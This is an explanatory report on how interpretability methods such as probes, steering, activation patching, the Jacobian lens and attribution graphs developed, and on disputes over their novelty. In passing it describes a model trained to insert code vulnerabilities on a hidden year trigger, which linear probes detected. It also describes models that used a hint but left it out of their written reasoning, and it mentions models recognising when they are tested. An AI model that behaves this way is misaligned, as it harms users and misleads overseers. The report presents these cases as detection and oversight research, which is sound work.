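# Whether interpretability methods for large AI models are new, and why access to frontier model internals matters

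## What it means to study a model's internals

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). The technique turns a language model's intermediate computation into a ranked list of words. They used it to describe a kind of working memory in Claude, the model developed by their employer, Anthropic. The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel replied in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026) that, by the team's own account, a simpler technique from 2020, the logit lens, already captured much of the same structure.

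Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs, in this report by examining its internals. Often a laboratory publishes a result about one of its largest models, and researchers elsewhere answer that the technique was already in use on smaller ones. Judging such an exchange requires some knowledge of what can be examined inside a model and who has the access to examine it, as well as some care about what "new" means.

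### Weights, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that define it and stay the same whoever uses it. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) recounts how the researcher Chris Olah compared interpretability to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. In that comparison, the weights correspond to the program and the activations to the values its variables take while it runs.

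Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, which arrange most of their weights in a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. In every layer, an attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and a second block processes the information gathered at each position. Both blocks add their results to the vector, so its earlier contents remain part of the sum. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token.

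Very little of a model's internal computation reaches the person reading its output. At every position, the model computes several thousand numbers per layer to choose one token. In an example from *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Claude Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The Jacobian lens detects 21 in the middle layers, then 42, then 49, matching the order of the steps. A user who asked only for the answer would see 49 and could not tell whether the model had calculated it in steps or recalled it.

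A model's text can also stay the same when its internals change. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish, without naming the language, and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, Claude now answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in good Spanish, so the continuation alone would not have revealed the change.

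Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, close only part of the gap. Dave Bergmann of IBM, in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (2026), describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which researchers added a hint to the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. The models often left the hint out of their written reasoning, even when they had evidently used it. A consideration's absence from the written working is therefore weak evidence that it played no part. The written working is still worth reading. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's invitation, points out that writing things down lets a model take many more sequential steps than one pass through its layers allows, so models tend to write out intermediate results on hard problems. He expects this to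 hold less well as larger models fit more work into a single pass.

### Probing, steering and patching

Researchers can record every activation in a model and still not know what the numbers mean. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for concepts in combinations of neurons. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka formally define a feature as a direction in the space of activations. Much of the field's practical work consists of three operations on activations, which can be shown with a toy model whose activations have only two entries.

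Probing means training a simple classifier to predict some property from activations. To build a probe for Spanish, a researcher collects activations from passages in Spanish and in other languages, labels them, and fits a direction w that separates the two groups. Suppose w = (1, −1) and a new passage produces the activation h = (0.5, 2). The probe multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products, giving (1 × 0.5) + (−1 × 2) = −1.5. If the dividing line is at zero, the probe classifies the passage as not Spanish. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, since the classifier may have relied on a by-product that has no effect on later layers.

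Steering adds a chosen vector to the activation while the model is running. Adding 2w to h gives (0.5 + 2, 2 − 2) = (2.5, 0), and the probe's score on the new activation is 2.5. The score necessarily rises because the researcher moved the activation along the direction that the probe measures. The experiment tests whether the output changes after the remaining layers process the altered activation.

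Press coverage often describes steering in more dramatic terms. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes researchers injecting "thoughts" into models. In the July paper's version of this experiment, the Anthropic team told Claude that it might receive an injected thought, added the direction for "lightning" across the user's message, and asked what it detected. Claude reported lightning, and across 100 concepts it named the right one in a majority of trials. Adding a "lightning" vector may simply make the word "lightning" more likely, and Nanda raises a similar worry about some of the paper's other steering results. *J-Space* notes that the effect was strongest where the prompt called for a report, whereas a crude push towards the word should have shown up everywhere. This is some evidence against the worry, but it does not settle whether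 the model has any access to its own states. Derek Shiller repeated injection experiments on a wide range of models for *LLM Introspection* (2026), and he concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another. Suppose a second prompt, in Spanish, gives (3, 1) at the same layer and position, for a probe score of 2. The researcher runs the first prompt again, replaces (0.5, 2) with (3, 1), and checks whether the answer shifts towards the second prompt's answer. If it does, something in that vector helps cause the answer.

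Patching shows that something at that spot matters, but not what. Steering moved h only along w, which one can check by adding the vector's two entries, since they total 2.5 both before and after. Patching raises that sum to 4 because it copies every difference between the two runs at that spot, whether or not it relates to Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues therefore use a narrower form of patching that swaps only the activation's components along two chosen directions. On a question about the number of legs of the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the result is good evidence that the model uses an internal representation of the animal to reach the number.

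### Who can carry out these operations

A researcher with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the gradients, which measure how much a small change to one number inside the model would alter a later one. Probing requires reading activations, and steering and patching also require overwriting them, so all three are possible with white-box access but not with black-box access. A researcher with black-box access can ask a model which language a passage is in, but the reply is another output, with all the limits just described. In principle, a researcher could also have permission to read activations but not change them, which would allow probing but not steering or patching.

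A second pair of terms, open-weight and closed, describes the model rather than the researcher's access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, and with suitable hardware can read and change its activations. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access to the outputs. The type of model doesn't always determine the access someone has. Anthropic's staff have white-box access to Claude, though the model is closed to everyone else, and someone who uses Qwen through a chat website has only black-box access until they download the weights.

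Most frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at a given time, are closed, which tends to limit outsiders more than the price of computing does. Nanda reports that his group fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model with 397 billion weights, in about an hour on eight high-end chips. The lens seemed to do reasonably well on their tests, though they did not check it thoroughly. Anthropic has published the code for the lens, but nobody outside the company can fit it to Claude at any price. Outsiders can therefore repeat the full method but cannot check what Anthropic's team found in the model it studied.

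### Five things "new" can mean

An interpretability study can be new in at least five respects, and most studies are new in only one or two of them.

- The idea, or the principle behind a technique: the logit lens introduced the idea of reading a middle layer through the model's own final output step.
- The method, or the algorithm that puts a principle to work: in October 2026 Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, kept the principle of the Jacobian lens but fitted a separate correction to each cluster of activations, which gave more reliable readouts in their tests.
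- The scale, or the size of the model under study: in 2024 OpenAI sorted the internals of GPT-4 into 16 million patterns, a few weeks after Anthropic had extracted millions from Claude 3 Sonnet, as the blogger Simon Willison noted at the time.
- The finding, or what the study shows about a model: Claude's ability to write Spanish survives an intervention that changes its answer about Spanish-language authors.
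- The use, or the purpose the work serves: in late 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic applied steering to the question of whether a model can report on its own internal states.

Two people could accept everything in the July paper and still disagree about whether the work is new. They could agree that the logit lens came first, that the Jacobian lens adds a correction for the average effect of the later layers, that the correction makes earlier layers legible, and that the Spanish experiment came out as reported. One is thinking of the idea and says there is nothing new here, while the other is thinking of the finding and calls it a breakthrough. No experiment could settle the matter, because they expect the same result from every experiment. They disagree about which kind of novelty counts, and perhaps about who deserves the credit.

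Nanda split the paper's argument into separate claims before judging any of them. He accepted that the Jacobian lens works better than the logit lens, but found that much less interesting than the evidence for a working memory inside the model. He said he had already suspected that such a memory existed, so the paper gave him new evidence for an idea he already had. Under Hoel's essay, a commenter who identified as an AI researcher called the paper "just a standard interpretability result" but credited it with recovering intermediate representations that the logit lens misses. These remarks are consistent if the first is about the novelty of the idea and the second is about the novelty of the method. Read that way, they are fairly close to Nanda's view.

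The older dispute between academic language researchers and the "mechanistic" school of interpretability has the same form. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that the academics accused the newcomers of "rediscovering" existing methods, and that the newcomers replied that their explanations gave deeper insight. Both sides could have been right, since the complaint was about methods and the reply was about findings.

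Some of the disagreement over the July paper is factual and would remain even if everyone agreed on terms. The team saw the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fall into three sharply separated blocks. Hoel cites an analysis of open-weight models that found no such sharp division, though he notes that it is an early result and not his own. Nanda's group looked for the blocks in Qwen 3.6 27B and found a similar but less clean pattern, with four or five overlapping bands. More measurements on more models could show whether the three-block pattern is common to language models in general or specific to one Claude model.

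## The view that the ideas were already known

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) give the fullest version of this view in *Mechanistic?*. They complain that people who studied language models had spent years on similar questions, with similar tools, when a second group arrived under a new name and largely overlooked them. They don't dispute the results that frontier laboratories publish. Both come from the older group, though they thank Olah and Nanda, two leading figures in the newer one, for discussing the paper with them.

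### Two communities

By 2016, language researchers were publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar. Most of those networks were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time. Transformers later replaced them. In 2018 the researchers held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. The ACL is the field's main professional body, and by 2020 it had given interpretability a track at its main conference.

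The word "mechanistic" came from research on images. Machine learning research at the time was still mostly about computer vision. Saphra found that over three times as many 2020 papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, cited the main vision conference as cited any ACL conference. In vision, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer, and many researchers had stopped trusting them. Olah, then at OpenAI, wanted to work out how a network's weights implement an algorithm. He has recalled a senior colleague at Google Brain telling him that "all interpretability is bullshit". He coined "mechanistic interpretability" so that people who felt that way would reconsider his work.

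Several of the OpenAI researchers moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 they switched from images to language. Saphra and Wiegreffe grant that the programme had been new in vision, but argue that in language it continued existing work. Language researchers, they say, had never relied mainly on saliency maps, and already trained probes, studied single neurons and attention patterns, and measured the geometry of representations. Saphra and Wiegreffe make a partial exception for induction heads, which Anthropic's team described in 2022. These attention heads work together to continue a repeated pattern, so that a model given "ABABA" predicts "B". Earlier researchers had catalogued single heads, and the Anthropic team explained how pairs of them interact.

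By 2024 people were using "mechanistic" in four ways. It could refer to causal explanations that run through a model's intermediate representations, any inspection of a model's internals, whatever members of the new community produced, or all interpretability research. Some of the new community's papers don't meet the causal definition, and some older language papers do. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher at MIT, remarked on social media that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

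### From word arithmetic to steering

Steering has the best-known precursor. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues at Google trained simple networks to assign each word a vector, with 640 numbers per word in their main comparison of designs. They built on an earlier observation that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". For example, if the vectors had only two numbers, with man at (1, 0), king at (1, 3) and woman at (2, 0), the result would be (1, 3) − (1, 0) + (2, 0) = (2, 3), and the program would look for the word nearest to (2, 3).

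The team wrote almost 20,000 such questions. Skip-gram, one of two designs they introduced, correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar. The marking was strict, counting even synonyms as errors, but the search skipped the words in the question, which made the test easier. In the royal example, "king" could never come out as the answer.

Ten years later, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues did similar arithmetic inside a running model in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. They then multiplied the difference by a chosen strength c and added it to the activations h for another prompt, giving h + c × (h_love − h_hate). Their first tests used GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and activations of 1,600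 numbers. Adding a vector for "weddings" at the best layer made the model write about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with roughly 2% without it. Gains on harder goals were smaller. On LLaMA-3 with 8 billion weights, a steering vector cut the average toxicity score from 0.114 to 0.108.

Steering kept the principle of word-vector arithmetic, which is to subtract one vector from another to isolate what differs between them, then add the difference to a third. Word vectors are fixed entries in a table, and the resulting sum is used only to look up a word. In steering, the sum goes back into a running model, so the experiment reveals something about how the model behaves. The purpose also changed, from grading word vectors in the work of Mikolov's team to controlling a model in that of Turner's.

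By 2016 researchers working on images were adding a "smile" direction to generated faces. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used gradient descent to find a vector that would make a GPT-2 model produce a given sentence, without changing the model's 117 million weights. Each sentence needed a new search. Turner and colleagues cite this work, the smile vectors and the word arithmetic, and their main claim to novelty is a direct way to compute the vector from as few as two prompts. Researchers now treat the link between steering and this earlier work as obvious. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical methods, puts steering under "Vector Arithmetic", and the background chapter of *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) starts with word embeddings.

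### Probes and what went wrong with them

Probing has changed the least. In 2016, Xing Shi and colleagues trained classifiers on a translation network's hidden states to test whether it had learned the grammar of the language it was translating from. Others looked for word classes, semantic roles or sentence length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that this work flourished from 2016 to 2019 and produced a large catalogue of information present in activations.

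Probing soon ran into a problem, because a flexible enough classifier can learn a task by itself, with little help from the model whose activations it reads. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label, so that "cat" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3, and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and the arbitrary labels with 95%. The 97% is then very weak evidence that the language model represents parts of speech. It would be stronger evidence if the probe's accuracy on the arbitrary labels were only 70%.

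Saphra and Wiegreffe add that, in badly designed experiments, probes seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones. Language researchers responded with simpler probes, measures that penalise complicated probes, and interventions. In 2018 Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used probes to study and improve how a model tracks grammatical agreement. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues published "amnesic probing", which removes a property from the activations and checks whether the model's predictions change.

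Today's linear probes use the 2016 method with different labels. Barez and colleagues describe a model that its makers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Linear probes could detect whether the hidden trigger was active, and ranked a triggered case above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time. Nobody was probing for hidden triggers in 2016, but the old doubt about whether a model uses what a probe detects applies just as much.

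Some recent work uses probes to steer models. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes to find attention heads that respond differently to true and false statements, then shifted those heads' activations in the direction associated with truth. Giulianelli and colleagues used probes differently, but they had already gone from reading a property to changing it in 2018.

### From mediation analysis to patching

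Activation patching is almost the same procedure as causal mediation analysis, an older statistical method for splitting an effect into the part that runs through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues applied this method to gender bias in GPT-2. Given a sentence about a nurse, the model tends to continue with "she". Replacing "nurse" with "man" shifts the preference to "he". To measure how much of the shift runs through a particular neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and set only that neuron to the value it takes when the sentence says "man".

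In an invented example, the odds of "she" over "he" are 4 for the nurse and 0.5 for the man, a drop of 3.5. If changing the one neuron lowers the odds from 4 to 3, the effect through that neuron is a drop of 1. Effects measured this way for different neurons may not add up to the total, because neurons interact. Setting the neuron in this way is now called activation patching.

That same year, Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts presented related experiments at the third BlackboxNLP workshop, so the technique appeared in the older community's venue. They studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two years later, the ROME paper used patching to locate facts inside GPT models and edit them. Nanda's widely read guide to the field, also from 2022, credited patching to ROME. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the guide also counted patching as mechanistic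 but did not count ROME, which depends on it.

Later researchers used the same replacement step to find where a model stores a fact, or which components together form a circuit for some task. They also made the replacements finer-grained, as in the spider-for-ant swap in the July 2026 paper, but Geiger, Potts and others had already published a method for swapping along learned directions.

### Citations, peer review and money

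Saphra and Wiegreffe support the charge that mechanistic interpretability researchers overlook earlier work partly by pointing to popular tutorials, which often begin their account of the literature on language models in 2021 or 2022. They also collect complaints from social media. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a 2023 paper on controlling models through their representations but objected that it ignored about five years of earlier work. Andreas wrote that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". These examples don't show how large the gap was, which would take a count of citations across the two literatures. At least one paper from the newer community, by Turner's group, has a careful section on its predecessors and a table showing where it fits among them.

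Until mid-2023, most of the newer work appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. For example, the forum post *ActAdd Steering Language Models without Optimization* introduced a full paper on the GPT-2 steering experiments, with some systematic tests added. Some people in AI safety argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Posting on forums also hid the work from language researchers, many of whom did not know that a second community existed. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database and found 960 entries for "interpretable machine learning" in 2024 and 23 for "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning". They note that such databases leave out blogs and forums.

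The newer label, mechanistic interpretability, attracted money and attention. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk, gave millions in grants for it, and student societies at elite universities discussed it over free meals. When Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech asked incoming doctoral students what excited them most, the overwhelming answer was mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that this money and attention explain why so many language researchers have adopted the term. That is plausible, and the grants are documented, but academics might also adopt a label because the people worth talking to use it. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with the field's recent popularity.

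### Casper's criticism of Anthropic

In May 2024 Anthropic published its study of Claude 3 Sonnet. The team had trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Stephen Casper of MIT responded the same day with *EIS XIII* (2024). Earlier that month he had listed ten things the paper might do and put a probability on each. The paper did all the things he had considered more likely than not and none of the others. He also scored the paper on a scale where zero meant it had exactly met his expectations, and it got −0.74.

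Casper praised the experiments but wrote that the paper omitted earlier research on interpretability illusions, naming a 2021 study of the language model BERT by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues. They had found that a neuron can seem to represent one simple concept in one dataset and something else in another. Casper thought Anthropic's method was prone to the same mistake. Peer reviewers normally catch such gaps, he wrote, and Anthropic did not take part in peer review. Its staff promoted each release heavily, this time alongside an article in *The New York Times*.

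Most of his post was about whether sparse autoencoders were useful. He wanted to see them beat existing methods at some practical task, and until then he worried that the work was closer to "safety washing" than to safety. He also blamed the publicity for confusion in politics. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes.

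Commenters disputed that last point. One wrote that Anthropic had never claimed to have solved interpretability and that the firm had made the error. Another reported that John Carmack, who had signed a similar letter to President Biden, later admitted the claim was false. Casper called the objections basically fair, but still thought that sentences like "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" had contributed to the misunderstanding. He asked researchers to write more defensively.

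Another commenter argued that the study was worth doing because there was a case for either result beforehand. The method might have worked worse on large models because it would be harder to optimise, or better because a larger model has less need to represent several concepts with the same neurons. The commenter added that independent researchers could run some of the experiments Casper wanted, but "they can't run the scaling experiment".

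A third asked whether steering Claude with the new features didn't count as a practical task. Casper answered that the team had picked demonstrations that suited its method. He said a fair test would fix a list of edits in advance and compare the results with those of other editing techniques, but conceded that the heavy computing needed up front would make the comparison awkward. Several people agreed with him that readers overrated Anthropic's papers. The replies mostly did not address the omitted literature or the lack of peer review, the two complaints closest to Saphra and Wiegreffe's.

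### What a resemblance can establish

Two groups can end up with similar methods because one borrowed from the other, because each found the same thing separately, or because both used the same standard mathematics. Fitting a classifier to a set of vectors is a textbook exercise, and anyone with a set of activations would probably try it eventually, whatever they had read. The similarity between old and new probes is therefore poor evidence of who borrowed from whom, and dates, citations and shared authors are better.

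On those grounds, patching descends directly from the older work. Belinkov is an author of both the 2020 paper on gender bias and ROME, so at least one person behind ROME had used the technique before. The later guide got the credit wrong, but the people who built ROME hardly needed to rediscover the idea. The case of steering is more mixed. Turner and colleagues name the earlier work their method came from, and they also report that Li's group arrived at a similar method independently. When two groups reach a method separately in the same year, earlier work has probably made it easy to find.

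Causal scrubbing may be a rediscovery. Researchers in the safety community devised it to test an explanation of a circuit by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is correct. A commenter on *EIS V*, an earlier post in Casper's series, noted its similarity to work by Geiger, Potts and Thomas Icard and wondered whether anyone had duplicated effort. The commenter admitted to not having looked closely, so the comment is only weak evidence of rediscovery.

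An older idea doesn't make a newer result false. Whether GPT-2-XL starts writing about weddings doesn't depend on what was published in 2013. If precedent made a result worthless, the 2013 word-vector paper would be worthless too, because it credits the king and queen example to previous research. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the analogy methods back further, to studies of word meaning that used no neural networks. Barez and colleagues go back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks learn concepts spread across many units. They also compare modern circuit-finding to attempts in the 1990s to extract simple automata from recurrent networks.

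Precedent makes a result less surprising. After word2vec, it was reasonable to expect that some concepts would correspond to directions in larger models too, so showing that they do should change a well-read person's views less than a newcomer's. Precedent also matters for credit, which researchers' careers depend on.

When researchers forget earlier work, they also lose the corrections to it. Language researchers had spent years learning how probes mislead. Someone who reinvents the probe without reading them gets the 2016 version and has to rediscover the need for baselines. Belinkov's objection to the 2023 paper concerned improved baselines as well as precedents, and Casper's best example was a paper on how such methods go wrong. I think this part of the case matters more than the argument about priority, because it bears on whether a new result is true.

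The newer community usually answers that it had a different goal. Many of its members came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning, because they feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and hoped that understanding models would reduce the risk. Olah wanted to find the algorithm in a network's weights, and whether the network had learned to tell nouns from verbs didn't matter for that goal. This is a good answer about the use of the work, since looking for a hidden trigger in a model's activations has a purpose that the grammar studies lacked. It is a weaker answer about method, since a probe for deception can fail in every way that a probe for nouns can, and it doesn't explain the reading lists. Barez and colleagues also observe that many researchers assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

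### Whether the two communities have merged

In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe saw signs that the two research communities shared a focus, but not that they had merged. At a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023, Nanda had conceded that the newer community was not submitting work to the specialised NLP venues. The ACL's old restrictions on posting papers before review had discouraged people from submitting, but the ACL has since dropped those restrictions.

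Contact has grown since then. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. Eight months after his post, Casper was a co-author alongside Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and the paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. BlackboxNLP ran a shared task that year on a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) cites one of the entries. In August, Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, invited academic and industry researchers to a joint meeting about the next five years. The guests included Potts, who had helped introduce patching-style experiments in 2020. In the paper he circulated beforehand, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Potts wrote of "all of us in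 the field" and worried about sceptics outside it.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka believe that the clash led to a productive dialogue, though they also find that academics have not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic". Barez and colleagues write that scattered communities "increasingly converged under this term". Their survey is itself some of the better evidence for a merger, because its co-authors include Saphra and several other language researchers. Two years earlier, however, Saphra and Wiegreffe had warned that a shared label can make the groups look united while they keep duplicating each other's work. Joint papers and meetings are stronger evidence than a label, but they involve mostly senior people, and nobody seems to have checked whether newcomers now read the older literature.

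The field has not settled how peer review should work. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls on the field to develop guidelines through continuous collaborative reviewing. In the survey's map of methods, Barez and colleagues show formally published work in orange and work without peer review in green.

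## The view that work on frontier models is new

One can accept this history and still hold that work on frontier models is new. There are three independent arguments for this view. First, trying a method on a much larger model is an experiment with an uncertain result. Second, some of the tools have no close predecessor. Third, laboratories now study a model's internals to help decide whether it is safe to release, which was not why researchers probed LSTMs in 2016.

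### Scaling as an experiment

A method that works on a toy network may fail on a large one. Sparse autoencoders had produced readable features in very small networks, but at the start of 2024 it was an open question whether they would do so in large ones. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes a feature for "God" in a network of 512 neurons. Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the one Casper criticised, found readable features in that model too. One of his commenters said independent researchers couldn't run this scaling experiment.

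Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and its members are lukewarm about what they learned from scaling them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the finding that "nothing broke" at frontier scale as clearing a basic hurdle. For the first six months, the team mostly measured how accurately a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activations, and had no way to tell how much accuracy was enough. They learned more once they used the technique for specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on its features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes do, but this turned out to be largely false.

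Astral Codex Ten's account is more pessimistic. It reports that by 2024 and 2025, strategies that had worked on artificially simple models were failing on real ones, and teams that mapped the same model produced different maps. The two accounts are compatible, because the training procedure worked at larger scale even though many of the hopes attached to it were not met. Failures support the scaling argument as much as successes do, because nobody could have discovered them by studying the toy network.

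Small models may also have misled researchers in the other direction. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread its early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of the neuron directions he examined had one main function. *I Can See Everything*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects reactions to the work, which ranged from comparisons with the most famous paper in the field to interpretability researchers calling it fine. Mowshowitz himself judges it solid but in some ways overstated. If Cammarata is right, model size matters a great deal. But he did the audit outside any frontier laboratory, on an open-weight model, so it required a fairly large model but not access to private weights.

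DeepMind's team is now suspicious of work on toy models and GPT-2 Small, because it is too easy to study quirks that don't generalise. Some behaviour can't be studied in small models at all. One example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Nanda (2025) says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers could not study it properly even a year earlier because models weren't capable enough.

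### How an attribution graph works

Attribution graphs are a good candidate for a tool without a close predecessor. For a single prompt, an attribution graph shows which features led to the next token and how strongly they influenced one another. Anthropic introduced the graphs in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al.) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al.) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

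The researchers start by building a more readable stand-in for the model. They replace the second block in each layer, called an MLP, whose neurons are hard to read because they mix concepts. To do this, they train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs' computation by predicting their outputs from their inputs. This differs from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation. The transcoder makes its predictions using features, of which only about a hundred are active at any token position.

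"Cross-layer" means that a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. For layer 3, the prediction is D₁a₁ + D₂a₂ + D₃a₃, where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature activations in the first three layers. Each D is a learned matrix that converts one layer's activations into a contribution to layer 3. Training penalises wrong predictions, and it limits the number of active features by penalising them too. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features in total.

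Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. On an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, in a test that excluded tokens that were easy for the original to predict.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the copy by adding an error term at each layer and position, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong, and by reusing the attention patterns from the original model's run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original. Because the error terms guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

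When the attention patterns and the model's internal rescaling of its activations are held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The strength of an arrow in the graph is the source feature's activation multiplied by a weight, and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with activation 4 has a weight of 0.5 towards a feature for saying "Austin", so it contributes 2. A feature for saying a capital contributes 3 × 1 = 3, a "Dallas" feature contributes 5 × 0.2 = 1, and an error term contributes 0.5. The total input to the "Austin" feature is 6.5, and the graph shows every contribution to it.

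Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and arrows that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. It typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Since hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows can remain, the researchers group related features by hand and draw a simpler diagram.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the team treats it as a hypothesis and tests it on Claude. They suppress a group of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation, then check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. In the invented example, changing the activation of "Texas" from 4 to −4 would reduce its contribution to "Austin" from 2 to −2, and the total input to "Austin" from 6.5 to 2.5. Claude might not match this calculation, because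 its attention patterns can change and its computation may differ from the one in the graph.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might do this in two steps, first identifying Texas as the state and then finding its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". They also found signs of a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

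Suppressing the Dallas features in Haiku weakened the Texas features but left those for saying a capital largely unaffected, and the model named the capitals of other states. When the team suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. The team then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and used the California features from that run to replace the Texas features in the Dallas prompt, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence about Dallas would not produce that answer, so the swap is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step. For some swaps with places that are not US states, the team had to apply the substituted features more strongly.

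Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried" and describe their published cases as a biased sample of the successes. Even a good graph captures a small fraction of what the model does. It doesn't explain why attention moved information from one position to another, and nobody can interpret the error terms. The procedure also guarantees some of the agreement between graph and intervention by holding the earlier layers at set values, so the team gives most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

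*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a write-up of a one-week project, describes another problem, found in a toy network whose workings the researchers knew in advance. A cross-layer transcoder represented a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps, though its predictions were still correct. The penalty on active features encouraged this error. In the Dallas case, such an error would hide the Texas step but could not easily create a false one. The shortcut is harder to trust, because part of it could be a two-step computation that the transcoder represented as one step.

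### How much of this was new

Lindsey and colleagues write that many of the phenomena in their paper "have been explored before", though they claim to add insight "in the context of a frontier model". Earlier researchers had already found evidence of multi-step reasoning and of planning. In the paper's example of planning, Haiku is given a line of verse that ends in "grab it" and writes a second line that ends in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Changing these features affected the final word only when the change was made at the line break. The team found such planned words in about half of the poems it investigated.

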